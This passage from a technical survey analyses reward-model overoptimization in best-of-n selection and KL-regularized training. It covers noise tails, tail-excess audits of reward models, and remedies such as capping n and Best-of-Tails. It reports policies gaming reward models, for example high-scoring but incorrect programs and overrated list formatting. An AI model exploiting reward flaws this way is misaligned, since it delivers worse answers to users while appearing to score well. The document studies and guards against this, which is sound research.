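where R lies between a lowest and a highest value and ε is independent of R. What best-of-n eventually returns then depends on how much a very high score says about R.

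The simplest case has R = 1 for good responses and R = 0 for bad ones. A good response scores s when its error is s − 1, and a bad one when its error is s. The likelihood ratio at s is therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error. The next table compares three kinds of error: normal; Laplace, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero; and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails.

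| Error | Ratio at s = 4 | Ratio at s = 10 | Ratio at s = 100 | Limit of best-of-n, π = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 33 | 13,000 | 10⁴³ | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 20% |

To reach the same score, a bad response needs one more unit of error than a good one. Under normal noise, that extra unit becomes less likely as the score rises, so an extreme score almost certainly belongs to a good response. Under Laplace noise, the extra unit lowers the likelihood by the same factor at every high score, so very high scores are no more informative than fairly high ones. Under power-law noise, the extra unit hardly matters far out in the tail. Nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error, which good and bad responses are equally likely to have, so selecting the highest-scoring of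 many responses ends up no better than picking one at random.

For true rewards with more than two levels, Gui and colleagues prove that the limit depends on one number λ, the slope that −log p(ε) approaches as ε grows. As n increases, the mean true reward of the selected response approaches

E[R · exp(λR)] / E[exp(λR)],

with averages taken over the policy's responses. For normal noise λ is infinite and the limit is the highest possible true reward. For Laplace noise of scale b, λ = 1/b and the limit lies between the average and the highest reward. For Student's t, Pareto and log-normal noise λ is zero, which leaves the plain average.

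In the first two cases, drawing more responses never reduces the expected true reward. This holds for any noise whose log density is concave, meaning that the log density's slope never increases. If the log density is not concave everywhere, then for some pair of reward levels, the expected true reward falls as the score rises over part of its range.

The benefit of drawing more responses also depends on the noise. Under normal noise, with quality spread evenly up to its maximum, the shortfall from the best reward is about σ/√(2 ln n) for large n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so going from 100 to 10,000 responses removes only about 30% of it. Under Laplace noise, the reward soon levels off and further responses don't help. Under Student's t noise there is a best n, which is smaller when the tails are heavier. When half of the responses are good, Gui and colleagues find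 that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the noise hardly changed the best n and mainly affected how much selection gained.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had earlier proved a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for true rewards without an upper limit. They modelled selection as keeping only responses that score above a rising threshold. If the independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the mean true reward of the remaining responses returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the mean grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also studied heavy tails in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which a later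 section covers.

Two of these cases fit Yano and colleagues' critical case. They expected it to be very rare in practice because, with normal scores, it requires correct and incorrect responses to have identical score distributions. But it always occurs under independent noise with exponential or power-law tails, because the two distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift.

### Simulations of the three noise types

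Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated scores. They used 162 settings, combining three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and counted a decline only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

The main results use true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With normal noise, true reward was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. Laplace noise never produced a confirmed decline in true reward, but Student's t noise with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at every correlation.

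With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the average. The return is slow. By the paper's calculation, the factor governing it has fallen only to 0.81 at n = 512, compared with 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom. A curve that rises over the whole tested range is therefore weak evidence about the type of noise.

A better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. Accuracy can likewise improve while the type of tail, and hence the limit, stays the same.

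Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has the same effect as a large share. If one response in 10,000 receives a power-law error and the rest receive normal errors, the most extreme scores still come from the responses with power-law errors as n grows, and the quality of the selected response eventually falls back to the average. At n = 100, though, such a response is present only about 1% of the time, so tests at that size would hardly ever reveal the problem.

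### When bad responses have noisier scores

Independence between error and true reward is a strong assumption. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that if true rewards were normally distributed and the noise were normal and independent, true reward would keep rising with the score. In their experiments it fell, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Kwa and colleagues suggested that it fell because error and true reward were not independent.

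The simplest kind of dependence is noise that is larger for some qualities than for others. Let the error be normal with a standard deviation σ(r) that depends on the true reward r. The log-likelihood of a score s is then

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² + terms that don't grow with s.

If σ(r) is the same for every r, so is the first term, and the second term favours high true rewards. If σ(r) varies, the first term dominates at large s because s² grows faster than s, and it favours the true reward with the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that, in this case, best-of-n converges to the true reward r at which σ(r) is largest, provided there is only one such r. If that r is below the policy's average true reward, best-of-n with a large n does worse than choosing a response at random.

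For Model B, for example, a score of 5 is 5 standard deviations above the mean for good responses but only 4.3 above the mean for bad ones, even though bad responses have a lower mean. So a bad response is about 30 times as likely as a good one to score above 5.

This outcome is worse than what heavy-tailed independent noise produces. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Independent power-law noise leads to the weak form, where the selected responses are only average in quality, while noise concentrated on bad responses can make them worse than average.

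The simulations confirmed this as well. In 12 further settings, the noise grew or shrank exponentially with true reward. True reward was highest at n = 512 in all six settings where good responses had the noisier scores. In the six where bad responses had the noisier scores, four showed a confirmed decline in true reward, after peaks at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The largest loss was 1.94, more than the difference between the average and the best possible reward, so selection ended up worse than random choice. In the setting that peaked at n = 32, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83%, yet true reward fell by 0.60 between the peak and n = 512. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared within 512 responses.

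If the score is R(1 + ε) with normal ε, the noise grows as the true reward R moves away from zero in either direction. Selection then converges to the worst response if the lowest reward is further from zero than the highest. If both are equally far, the s² terms tie and the next term favours the response with the highest reward, as the simulations showed.

Dependence between true reward and error can be harmless, and it can occur without a change in spread. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model true reward and error as jointly normal and correlated. If the true reward has a larger variance than the error, it still rises without limit as the score does. In this model, the true reward can fall as the score rises only if the two are negatively correlated overall. Pairwise accuracy would then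 be below 50%, and an ordinary benchmark could detect the fault. Uneven spreads are more dangerous for an evaluator because accuracy can stay high despite them.

In the second example, the error follows a power law, and the largest errors occur with the smallest true rewards. Selection drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this example an extreme error from a lighter-tailed distribution requires an even smaller true reward. Tail weight alone therefore doesn't determine how much damage selection does.

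### Why normal scores can both help and harm

Gui and colleagues prove that normal noise never makes best-of-n worse, while Yano and colleagues prove that normal scores can drive its accuracy to zero. These results are compatible because Gui and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of response quality. When responses are only good or bad, independent noise gives both score distributions the same shape and therefore the same spread, as in model A. Yano and colleagues also allow bad responses to have a wider spread of scores (σ₋ > σ₊), so the size of the error depends on whether the response is good.

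Gui and colleagues connect the cases through the likelihood ratio. For normal scores, its logarithm at a high score s is approximately

(s²/2) · (1/σ₋² − 1/σ₊²).

This goes to minus infinity when the incorrect responses have the wider spread, which is the decline Yano and colleagues found. In model B it is about −0.41s². When the spreads are equal, the s² term vanishes and the gap between the means determines the result.

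The same reasoning applies to other distributions. When enough responses are drawn, the group with the heavier type of tail supplies the top score. If both tails are of the same type, the group with the larger scale does, and the higher mean matters only if the scales also match. A heavy tail in the pooled scores is therefore not a fault in itself. As Yano and colleagues point out, best-of-n keeps improving on such scores if the heavy tail belongs to the correct responses.

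An evaluator can check the type of tail by plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect responses above each score. If the noise is independent of quality, the plot keeps getting steeper for normal noise, approaches a sloping straight line for noise with an exponential tail, and flattens out for noise with a heavier tail. If the noise may depend on quality, the evaluator also has to plot the correct responses and see which curve is higher at the scores that best-of-n will select.

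## What the upper tails of real reward models look like

Two studies have measured the upper tails of real reward models' scores for correct and incorrect responses, and their results seem to conflict. Yano and colleagues found that scores for incorrect responses usually have the wider spread, which would make best-of-n eventually fail as n grows if the scores were normally distributed. Gui and colleagues found a bad upper tail in only 6 of 65 combinations of reward model and task.

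### Scores of 10,000 responses per problem

Yano and colleagues used a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-policy pairs. The problems cover school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and competitive programming (CodeContests). They scored the responses with six reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. Four belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one (RB2 in the table) comes from the developers of RewardBench 2, and the sixth is RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

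The table covers three combinations of task and policy. In each cell, the first number describes correct responses and the second incorrect ones.

| Reward model | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B: means | variances | MATH, Llama 3 8B: means | variances | MATH, Pythia 12B: means | variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2.0 / 4.3 | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 |
| RB2 | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.37 / 1.3 | −0.07 / −1.0 | 0.87 / 1.8 | −3.8 / −5.3 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
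| Skywork Llama 8B | 11 / 5.7 | 22 / 28 | 18 / 11 | 53 / 74 | 0.29 / −6.1 | 42 / 48 |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 5.3 | 6.1 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 8.1 | −0.93 / −4.2 | 9.6 / 11 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 6.3 | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | 5.3 / 1.2 | 17 / 15 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 |

Correct responses have the higher mean in all 18 combinations, and incorrect responses have the larger variance in 16. The two exceptions are Skywork Qwen 4B on MATH with either policy. Correct responses also have the higher mean on 89% of individual problems. On 71% of all problems, correct responses have the higher mean and incorrect responses have the larger variance. If scores were normally distributed, best-of-n would first improve and then decline as n grows on all of that 71%.

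The decline could still start far beyond any practical n. For MATH with Llama 3 8B, the previous section's formula for the crossover n* gives about 4 for RAMO and about a million for Skywork Llama 8B. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the inputs are rounded.

Variance also counts very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. On GSM8K, five of the six reward models gave both correct and incorrect responses a long tail on the low side, so part of the extra variance of incorrect responses is harmless. On responses from Pythia 12B, an older and weaker policy model, four reward models gave incorrect responses a longer tail on the high side, while the scores of correct responses were roughly symmetrical. The variances of the two groups were nearly equal in these cases, so they understate the risk of selecting an incorrect response.

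Yano and colleagues also tested which standard distributions fit the scores, using MATH with Pythia 12B. For Skywork Qwen 8B, a normal distribution passed the test on 41% of problems for correct responses and 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed normal distribution passed on 56% for correct responses and 41% for incorrect ones. Student's t, which allows heavy tails on both sides, barely improved on the normal distribution. But the reported likelihoods suggest that each fit used only about 300 incorrect responses, of which three would lie in the top 1%. The fits therefore describe the bulk of the scores much better than the upper tail, which determines the result of best-of-1,000 selection.

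Accuracy is more direct evidence. The team simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing n of the 10,000 responses. The table gives the percentage of correct selections for two reward models, first over all problems and then over a subset the team classed as reward hacking.

| n | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B, all problems | 33.5 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
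| Skywork Qwen 8B, subset | 15.7 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| RB2, all problems | 31.5 | 33.0 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| RB2, subset | 19.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 5.7 |

Skywork Qwen 1.7B and 4B behave similarly, with average accuracy still rising at n = 8,192. The team saw declines most often with the RAMO reward model.

The steep fall in the subset calls for some caution because Yano and colleagues do not state how they chose its problems. A draw of 8,192 from a problem's 10,000 responses includes the highest-scoring one at least 56% of the time, and 82% of the time if no response can be drawn twice. Accuracy at n = 8,192 therefore depends largely on one response per problem. If the team chose problems because accuracy fell on them, the subset would mostly contain problems whose highest-scoring response happened to be wrong.

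### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues measure the upper tail without assuming a distribution. Tail excess is the mean true reward of the highest-scoring responses to a prompt minus the mean true reward of all responses to it. With Q(u) as the mean true reward at score quantile u, the tail excess above quantile τ is

E_τ = (1/(1 − τ)) ∫_τ¹ Q(u) du − E[R],

where R is the true reward. When each response is correct or incorrect, this is the share of correct responses in the tail minus the share π in the whole pool. It is negative exactly when the ROC curve lies below the diagonal at that threshold. Like best-of-n, it depends only on the order of the scores.

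Tail excess depends heavily on how much of the tail the evaluator includes. The figures below give tail excess in percentage points for the three example models with π = 20%.

| Part of the scores | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12.5% | +33 | +20 | +45 |
| Top 1% | +57 | +8 | +79 |
| Top 0.1% | +68 | −7 | +80 |

Model B looks useful in the top eighth of its scores, and its fault appears only in the top thousandth.

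### An audit of 13 reward models

Gui and colleagues computed the measure for 13 reward models on five tasks (65 combinations), using PPE's pools of 32 responses per prompt. They took the top four of the 32 responses as the tail. Tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on the Python tasks of MBPP-Plus. In the table, "loss" is the drop in the share of correct selections from the best n to n = 32.

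| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Loss by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

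Only Eurus met the team's strict definition of a decline, which requires a rise followed by a fall too large to be sampling noise. For the last four models in the table, a single random program was better than any selection by the reward model. All six models also ranked programs with accuracy close to or below chance, so ordinary pairwise accuracy on code would have revealed the problem, though an average over all five tasks could have hidden it.

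The small values are uncertain. Each combination's tail contains about 2,000 responses, which implies a margin of error of roughly two points, larger in magnitude than Eurus's −1.4. When the team widened the tail to the top eight responses, Eurus moved to +0.3 and the other five stayed negative.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs were more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and were more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a description of it. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions. These correlations do not show which feature raised the scores.

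Tail excess depended as much on the policy as on the reward model. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs from Llama 3 8B but −12.7 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had positive tail excess with some policies and negative with others. A developer therefore can't assume that an n that is safe for one policy is safe for another.

### Does tail excess predict more than accuracy does?

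To test the predictive value of tail excess, Gui and colleagues split the prompts of each combination into two halves. On one half, they computed tail excess and found the n between 1 and 32 with the highest accuracy. On the other, they measured whether capping n at that value beat best-of-32. They repeated this with the halves swapped, which gave 130 tests in total. The cap clearly helped in nine, eight on MBPP-Plus and one on GPQA's science questions.

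The AUC in the next table is the chance that a predictor ranks a test where the cap helped above one where it didn't.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the unlabelled top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and rank accuracy both predict well, and the difference between them is within sampling error. With 32 responses, these data do not show that tail excess gives much extra warning to an evaluator who already measures accuracy on the right task and policy. Simulations in the previous section produced a reward model with 83% rank accuracy and a harmful tail, but no such case appeared here. Tail excess has the practical advantage of showing which values of n are at risk. A fault in the top eighth of the scores affects best-of-8, while a fault in the top 1% matters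 mostly from around n = 100.

### A controlled test with the question removed

Gui and colleagues also generated larger pools of 256 answers per problem, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored these answers twice, once with the question and once without it. Since the answers stayed fixed, any change in best-of-n results had to come from the scores.

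With the question present, none of the eight combinations of reward model and task showed a decline beyond sampling error. Without the question, only Tulu-3 8B on MATH showed such a decline. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6.0 points. The responses in the top 1% of its scores went from better than average to worse than average.

The answer-only test hid the question, which seems an obvious explanation for the result, but the unfamiliar format could also have contributed. The answer took the place of the user's message, whereas normally it is the assistant's reply to that message. Two further tests kept the normal format. One replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", and the other used the question from a different problem.

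| What Tulu-3 8B received | Rank accuracy | Top-1% tail excess (points) | Peak n | Fall from peak to n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, within sampling error |
| Answer as the user's message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, within sampling error |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, within sampling error |

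With the placeholder, the reward model still lacked the question, but the decline disappeared. Missing information alone therefore can't explain the failure, and the change of format probably contributed. Skywork Qwen3-4B performed well in the answer-only format, with a tail excess of +10.1 points and its highest accuracy at n = 256. Evaluators should score responses in exactly the chat format the developer will use, because a formatting error can create a bad tail that the reward model does not otherwise have.

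### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two teams worked with different data and looked for different signs of trouble.

| | Yano and colleagues | Gui and colleagues, PPE | Gui and colleagues, controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per problem | 10,000 | 32 | 256 |
| Tasks | mathematics, formal proofs, programming | mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming, instruction following | mathematics |
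| Policies | several, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 12B | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Reward models | 6, mostly from 2025 | 13, from 2024 or earlier | 4, three from 2025 |
| Sign of trouble | larger variance of incorrect scores | top-scoring responses worse than average | accuracy falls after a peak |

The number of responses explains much of the gap. In the subset that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork Qwen 8B was higher at n = 256 than at n = 32 and fell steeply only when n reached the thousands. Pools of 32 or 256 responses would therefore not have shown the drop.

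Negative tail excess is also a stricter sign of trouble than a larger variance in the scores of incorrect responses. It means that the top-scoring responses are already worse than average, whereas the larger variance predicts an eventual decline if scores are normally distributed. Model B has the larger variance but would not show negative tail excess in a pool of 32.

Averaging also matters, because Gui and colleagues average over about 500 prompts in each combination, and gains on most prompts can outweigh losses on a few. This happens in Yano and colleagues' data, where accuracy over all problems rises up to n = 8,192 while accuracy on the subset collapses. PPE also leaves out most prompts with very few correct responses, where incorrect responses have many more chances to get the top score.

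The results suggest that bad tails rarely lower average accuracy at n = 32, but that selection fails on some individual problems when n reaches the thousands. The finding about code comes from reward models released by 2024, and the score statistics for newer models cover only mathematics, so it is unclear whether newer models still favour polished but incorrect programs.

### How many responses a tail estimate needs

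A pool of 32 responses per prompt gives best-of-n accuracy only up to n = 32, because no larger subset exists. Drawing 1,000 responses from the pool with replacement just gives the accuracy of the top-ranked response of the 32.

Adding prompts makes the estimate more precise without extending it further into the tail. PPE has about 16,000 responses per task, but the evaluator can rank each one only among the 32 responses to its prompt. The top-ranked response lies on average at the 97th percentile of the policy's scores for that prompt, and the evaluator can't tell from its rank whether it is at the 95th or the 99.9th.

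Gui and colleagues prove that this gap can hide any later decline. For any best-of-n curve and any pool size, there is another curve that stays arbitrarily close to the first up to that size and then returns to the policy's average.

Estimating the top 1% takes at least 100 responses per prompt, and many more labels in total. The controlled test on MATH had 128,000 labelled answers, about 1,280 of them in the top 1%, which gave a 95% margin of error of about 2 points on the tail excess. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a 5-point margin would need about 20,000 labelled answers and a 1-point margin about 500,000.

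Those figures are for an average over prompts. For a single prompt, 100 of 10,000 labelled responses fall in the top 1%, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A program can label that many responses for mathematics or code, but human raters can't for open-ended writing.

### Remedies that need labels

The simplest remedy is the cap on n that Gui and colleagues tested. If tail excess is negative on a labelled sample, the developer limits n to the value that gave the highest accuracy on that sample, and otherwise keeps the full budget. Compared with best-of-32, this raised accuracy on new prompts by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six with a negative tail. Four of those six gains remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For the four reward models whose best n was 1, the cap means not using the reward model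 on that task.

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues described earlier, also needs labelled responses. Gui and colleagues tested a related rule that keeps all 32 responses, converts their scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and selects a response of rank u with probability proportional to exp(λu). The choice is random when λ is zero and approaches best-of-32 as λ grows. Gui and colleagues chose the λ with the highest accuracy on the labelled half, whereas HedgeTune solves for a zero slope in true reward. The rule gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, almost the same as the cap.

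The cap is easier to explain and saves computation because the developer draws fewer responses. But both rules use one setting for a whole task, so they can't protect the few prompts on which selection fails while the average still rises. Neither rule gives any assurance when n is larger than the labelled pool.

### Remedies that use scores alone

A developer without labels can adjust the selection separately for each prompt. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores drawn so far, and refit them as more scores arrive. They treat the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses and the other as the scores of incorrect ones. If the lower distribution is wider, they calculate n* and stop sampling once they have that many responses, with a minimum of 32.

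At n = 8,192, this rule saved between 21% and 32% of the responses on four reward models and changed accuracy over all problems by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. At smaller budgets it sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, as with Skywork Qwen 8B at n = 1,024, from 37.9% to 37.5%. On the subset with declining accuracy, it raised RB2's accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, still well below the 19.0% that best-of-32 had reached. So the rule is better supported as a way to save computation than as protection against bad tails.

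Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose to keep all n responses and vary how strongly the selection favours high scores. They rescale the scores so that the highest possible score is 1. Ordering them as r₍₁₎ ≥ r₍₂₎ ≥ …, they estimate a tail index from the top K, where K is about the square root of n:

κ = (1/K) Σᵢ log[(1 − r₍K₊₁₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)], for i from 1 to K.

A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum. They call this a heavy tail, although it differs from the unbounded power-law tails of the previous section. With κ = 4, about 32% of responses lie within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5 only 0.01% do. They then set

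α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ over prompts, and pick a response at random with weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)). The constant λ sets the overall strength of selection. If λ is 0.1, a response with the top score is about 22,000 times as likely to win as one with a score of zero when α is close to 1, but only 11 times as likely when α is 2. Selection thus becomes more cautious when many scores crowd near the maximum.

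Hsu and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on the loss from imperfect selection. Strong selection is needed to find high scores when they are rare, but when they are common it gains little and magnifies the reward model's errors. The team tested the method with n up to 1,024 on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions, using three policies and four reward models. Best-of-n often raised true reward at first and then lowered it, while a rule fixed at α = 2 avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than the α = 2 rule without best-of-n's later decline. Since these comparisons are with the two extremes, part of the gain may come from using an intermediate strength, and a single fixed α between 1 and 2 would be a harder baseline.

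Unlabelled score spread had an AUC of only 0.355 in the PPE audit, which casts doubt on both methods. This result gives no evidence that a wide spread of top scores identifies the cases where a smaller n helps. The earlier example of model B shows why. Exchanging its labels leaves every score unchanged, so any method that uses only scores must make the same choice either way, but best-of-n peaks near n = 12 with the original labels and is lowest there with the exchanged ones.

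The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that correct responses have the higher mean, which held on 89% of their problems. Stopping can be harmful when correct responses have the lower mean and the wider spread, which occurred on only 1.4%. The AUC of 0.355 is not a direct test of the rule, because the rule relies on this assumption as well as the spread. The assumption would be less safe on the code tasks above, where four reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not.

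Best-of-Tails makes no such assumption about which responses are correct, so the finding is more damaging to it. An easy prompt with many correct, high-scoring responses can have the same κ as a prompt on which the reward model overrates many bad ones, and the method would be equally cautious on both. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 responses and that scores with several peaks can distort it, but a reward model that separates correct from incorrect responses well should produce two peaks.

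The audit did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because PPE's scores have no known maximum to rescale by. It also compared whole tasks using 32 responses per prompt, whereas Best-of-Tails adjusts to each prompt and used up to 1,024. A developer can still test either method by comparing its accuracy with that of plain best-of-n, at the same n, on a few hundred prompts with labelled responses from the intended policy.

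## What KL-regularized training does with the scores

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so its results can differ from those of best-of-n. The training objective has an exact solution, which makes the effect of the distances easy to calculate.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt x, the policy with the highest average score minus β times the KL divergence is

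π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, a lead of one point multiplies a response's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π_β.

The effect on good and bad responses follows by adding up these probabilities. The next two formulas are a derivation from the known optimum, not a published finding. Let plain π again stand for the share of the initial policy's responses that are good. Reweighting multiplies the total probability of good responses by E[exp(S₊/β)]/Z and that of bad responses by E[exp(S₋/β)]/Z. In the ratio Z cancels, so

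odds after training = π/(1 − π) × E[exp(S₊/β)] / E[exp(S₋/β)].

The last factor plays the part that T/F plays in rejection sampling. For a normal distribution, E[exp(S/β)] = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which gives

log of the factor = (μ₊ − μ₋)/β + (σ₊² − σ₋²)/(2β²).

The effect of the gap between the means scales with 1/β, and the effect of the difference between the variances scales with 1/β². When the KL penalty is weak (small β), training therefore favors the group with the wider spread, as best-of-n does when n is large.

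In the running example, the log of the factor is 1/β for model A, 1/β − 0.36/β² for model B and 1/β + 0.36/β² for model C. The table gives the share of good responses after training if 20% were good before.

| 1/β | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | 89% |
| 2.78 | 80% | 20% | 98% |
| 4 | 93% | 4% | 99.98% |

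Model B's gain peaks at 1/β ≈ 1.39 and disappears at 1/β ≈ 2.78, beyond which training makes the policy worse than it was before. Best-of-n does somewhat better with the same scores, reaching 39% near n = 12. Exponential reweighting shifts each group's normal score distribution upwards without narrowing it, so at the peak about 6% of responses score above 3.50, where bad responses are overrepresented, compared with 1.5% in best-of-12.

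As 1/β increases, the log odds of a good response change at a rate equal to the mean score of good responses minus the mean score of bad ones, both measured under π_β. The two means are therefore equal at the peak. For model B, both are 1.89, which is also the score at which a response is most likely to be good. This rule holds for any score distributions, not only normal ones, so an evaluator can draw responses from a partly trained policy, label them and compare the two means on each prompt. If the good responses no longer score higher on average, a weaker penalty will lower their share.

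A policy has a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, so its set of possible responses is finite. Some response therefore has the highest score, and the normal formula fails when β is small enough. As β goes to zero, the best policy puts all its weight on that response, so the share of good responses goes to 100% if that response is good and to zero if it is bad. The formula is also hard to use with averages estimated from samples. At 1/β = 2.78, the average of exp(S₋/β) for model B comes mostly from bad responses that score around 3.8, and only about one bad response in 1,700 scores that high. Finally, the formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum, and the spread of the scores also affects how quickly training gets there.

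### Stretching the scores

At a fixed β, stretching the scores changes the best policy. Suppose a developer trains with model B at the best β, 0.72, and gets 33% good responses. Doubling every score would lower that share back to 20%, although best-of-n would still select the same responses. Doubling β as well would restore the 33%, but no choice of β can correct for a transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

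In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a transformation. They raised the absolute value of each score to a power κ and kept its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 2 becomes 256, but the order of the scores never changes, so neither does the result of best-of-n. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. With κ at 6, 8 or 10, true reward rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point, while the training score generally kept rising.

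Other transformations compress high scores instead. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response with score r_ref. The Bradley–Terry model then gives its probability of being good as sigmoid(r − r_ref). They train on the logarithm of this probability,

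u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref),

so the best policy multiplies each response's probability by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. Take two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original scores makes the second response ten times as likely relative to the first as it was before. With the transformed scores the factor is only 1.01. The reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so the smaller factor is more sensible.

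Because the transformation is strictly increasing, it doesn't change which response best-of-n selects with one reward model. It delays over-optimization but doesn't remove the cause. At β = 0.005, the factor of 1.01 grows to 6, whereas the original scores would give a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰. As β goes to zero, the policy still converges to the top-scoring response, even if that response is bad.

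Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data over a range of KL penalties. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores on each prompt. Training on transformed scores gave higher win rates than training on the original scores at every KL divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. The policy trained on transformed scores produced fewer very high and very low scores. It also formatted answers as lists and advised users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models overrated. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected for a constant that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref made results worse, because the arbitrary prompt constant then determined where the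 compression began.

The transformation does change which response best-of-n picks when a developer adds up the scores of several reward models. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their original scores have equal sums, but the sums of their transformed scores correspond to joint probabilities of 81% and 45%, if the two judgements are independent. Best-of-n therefore picks the first response.

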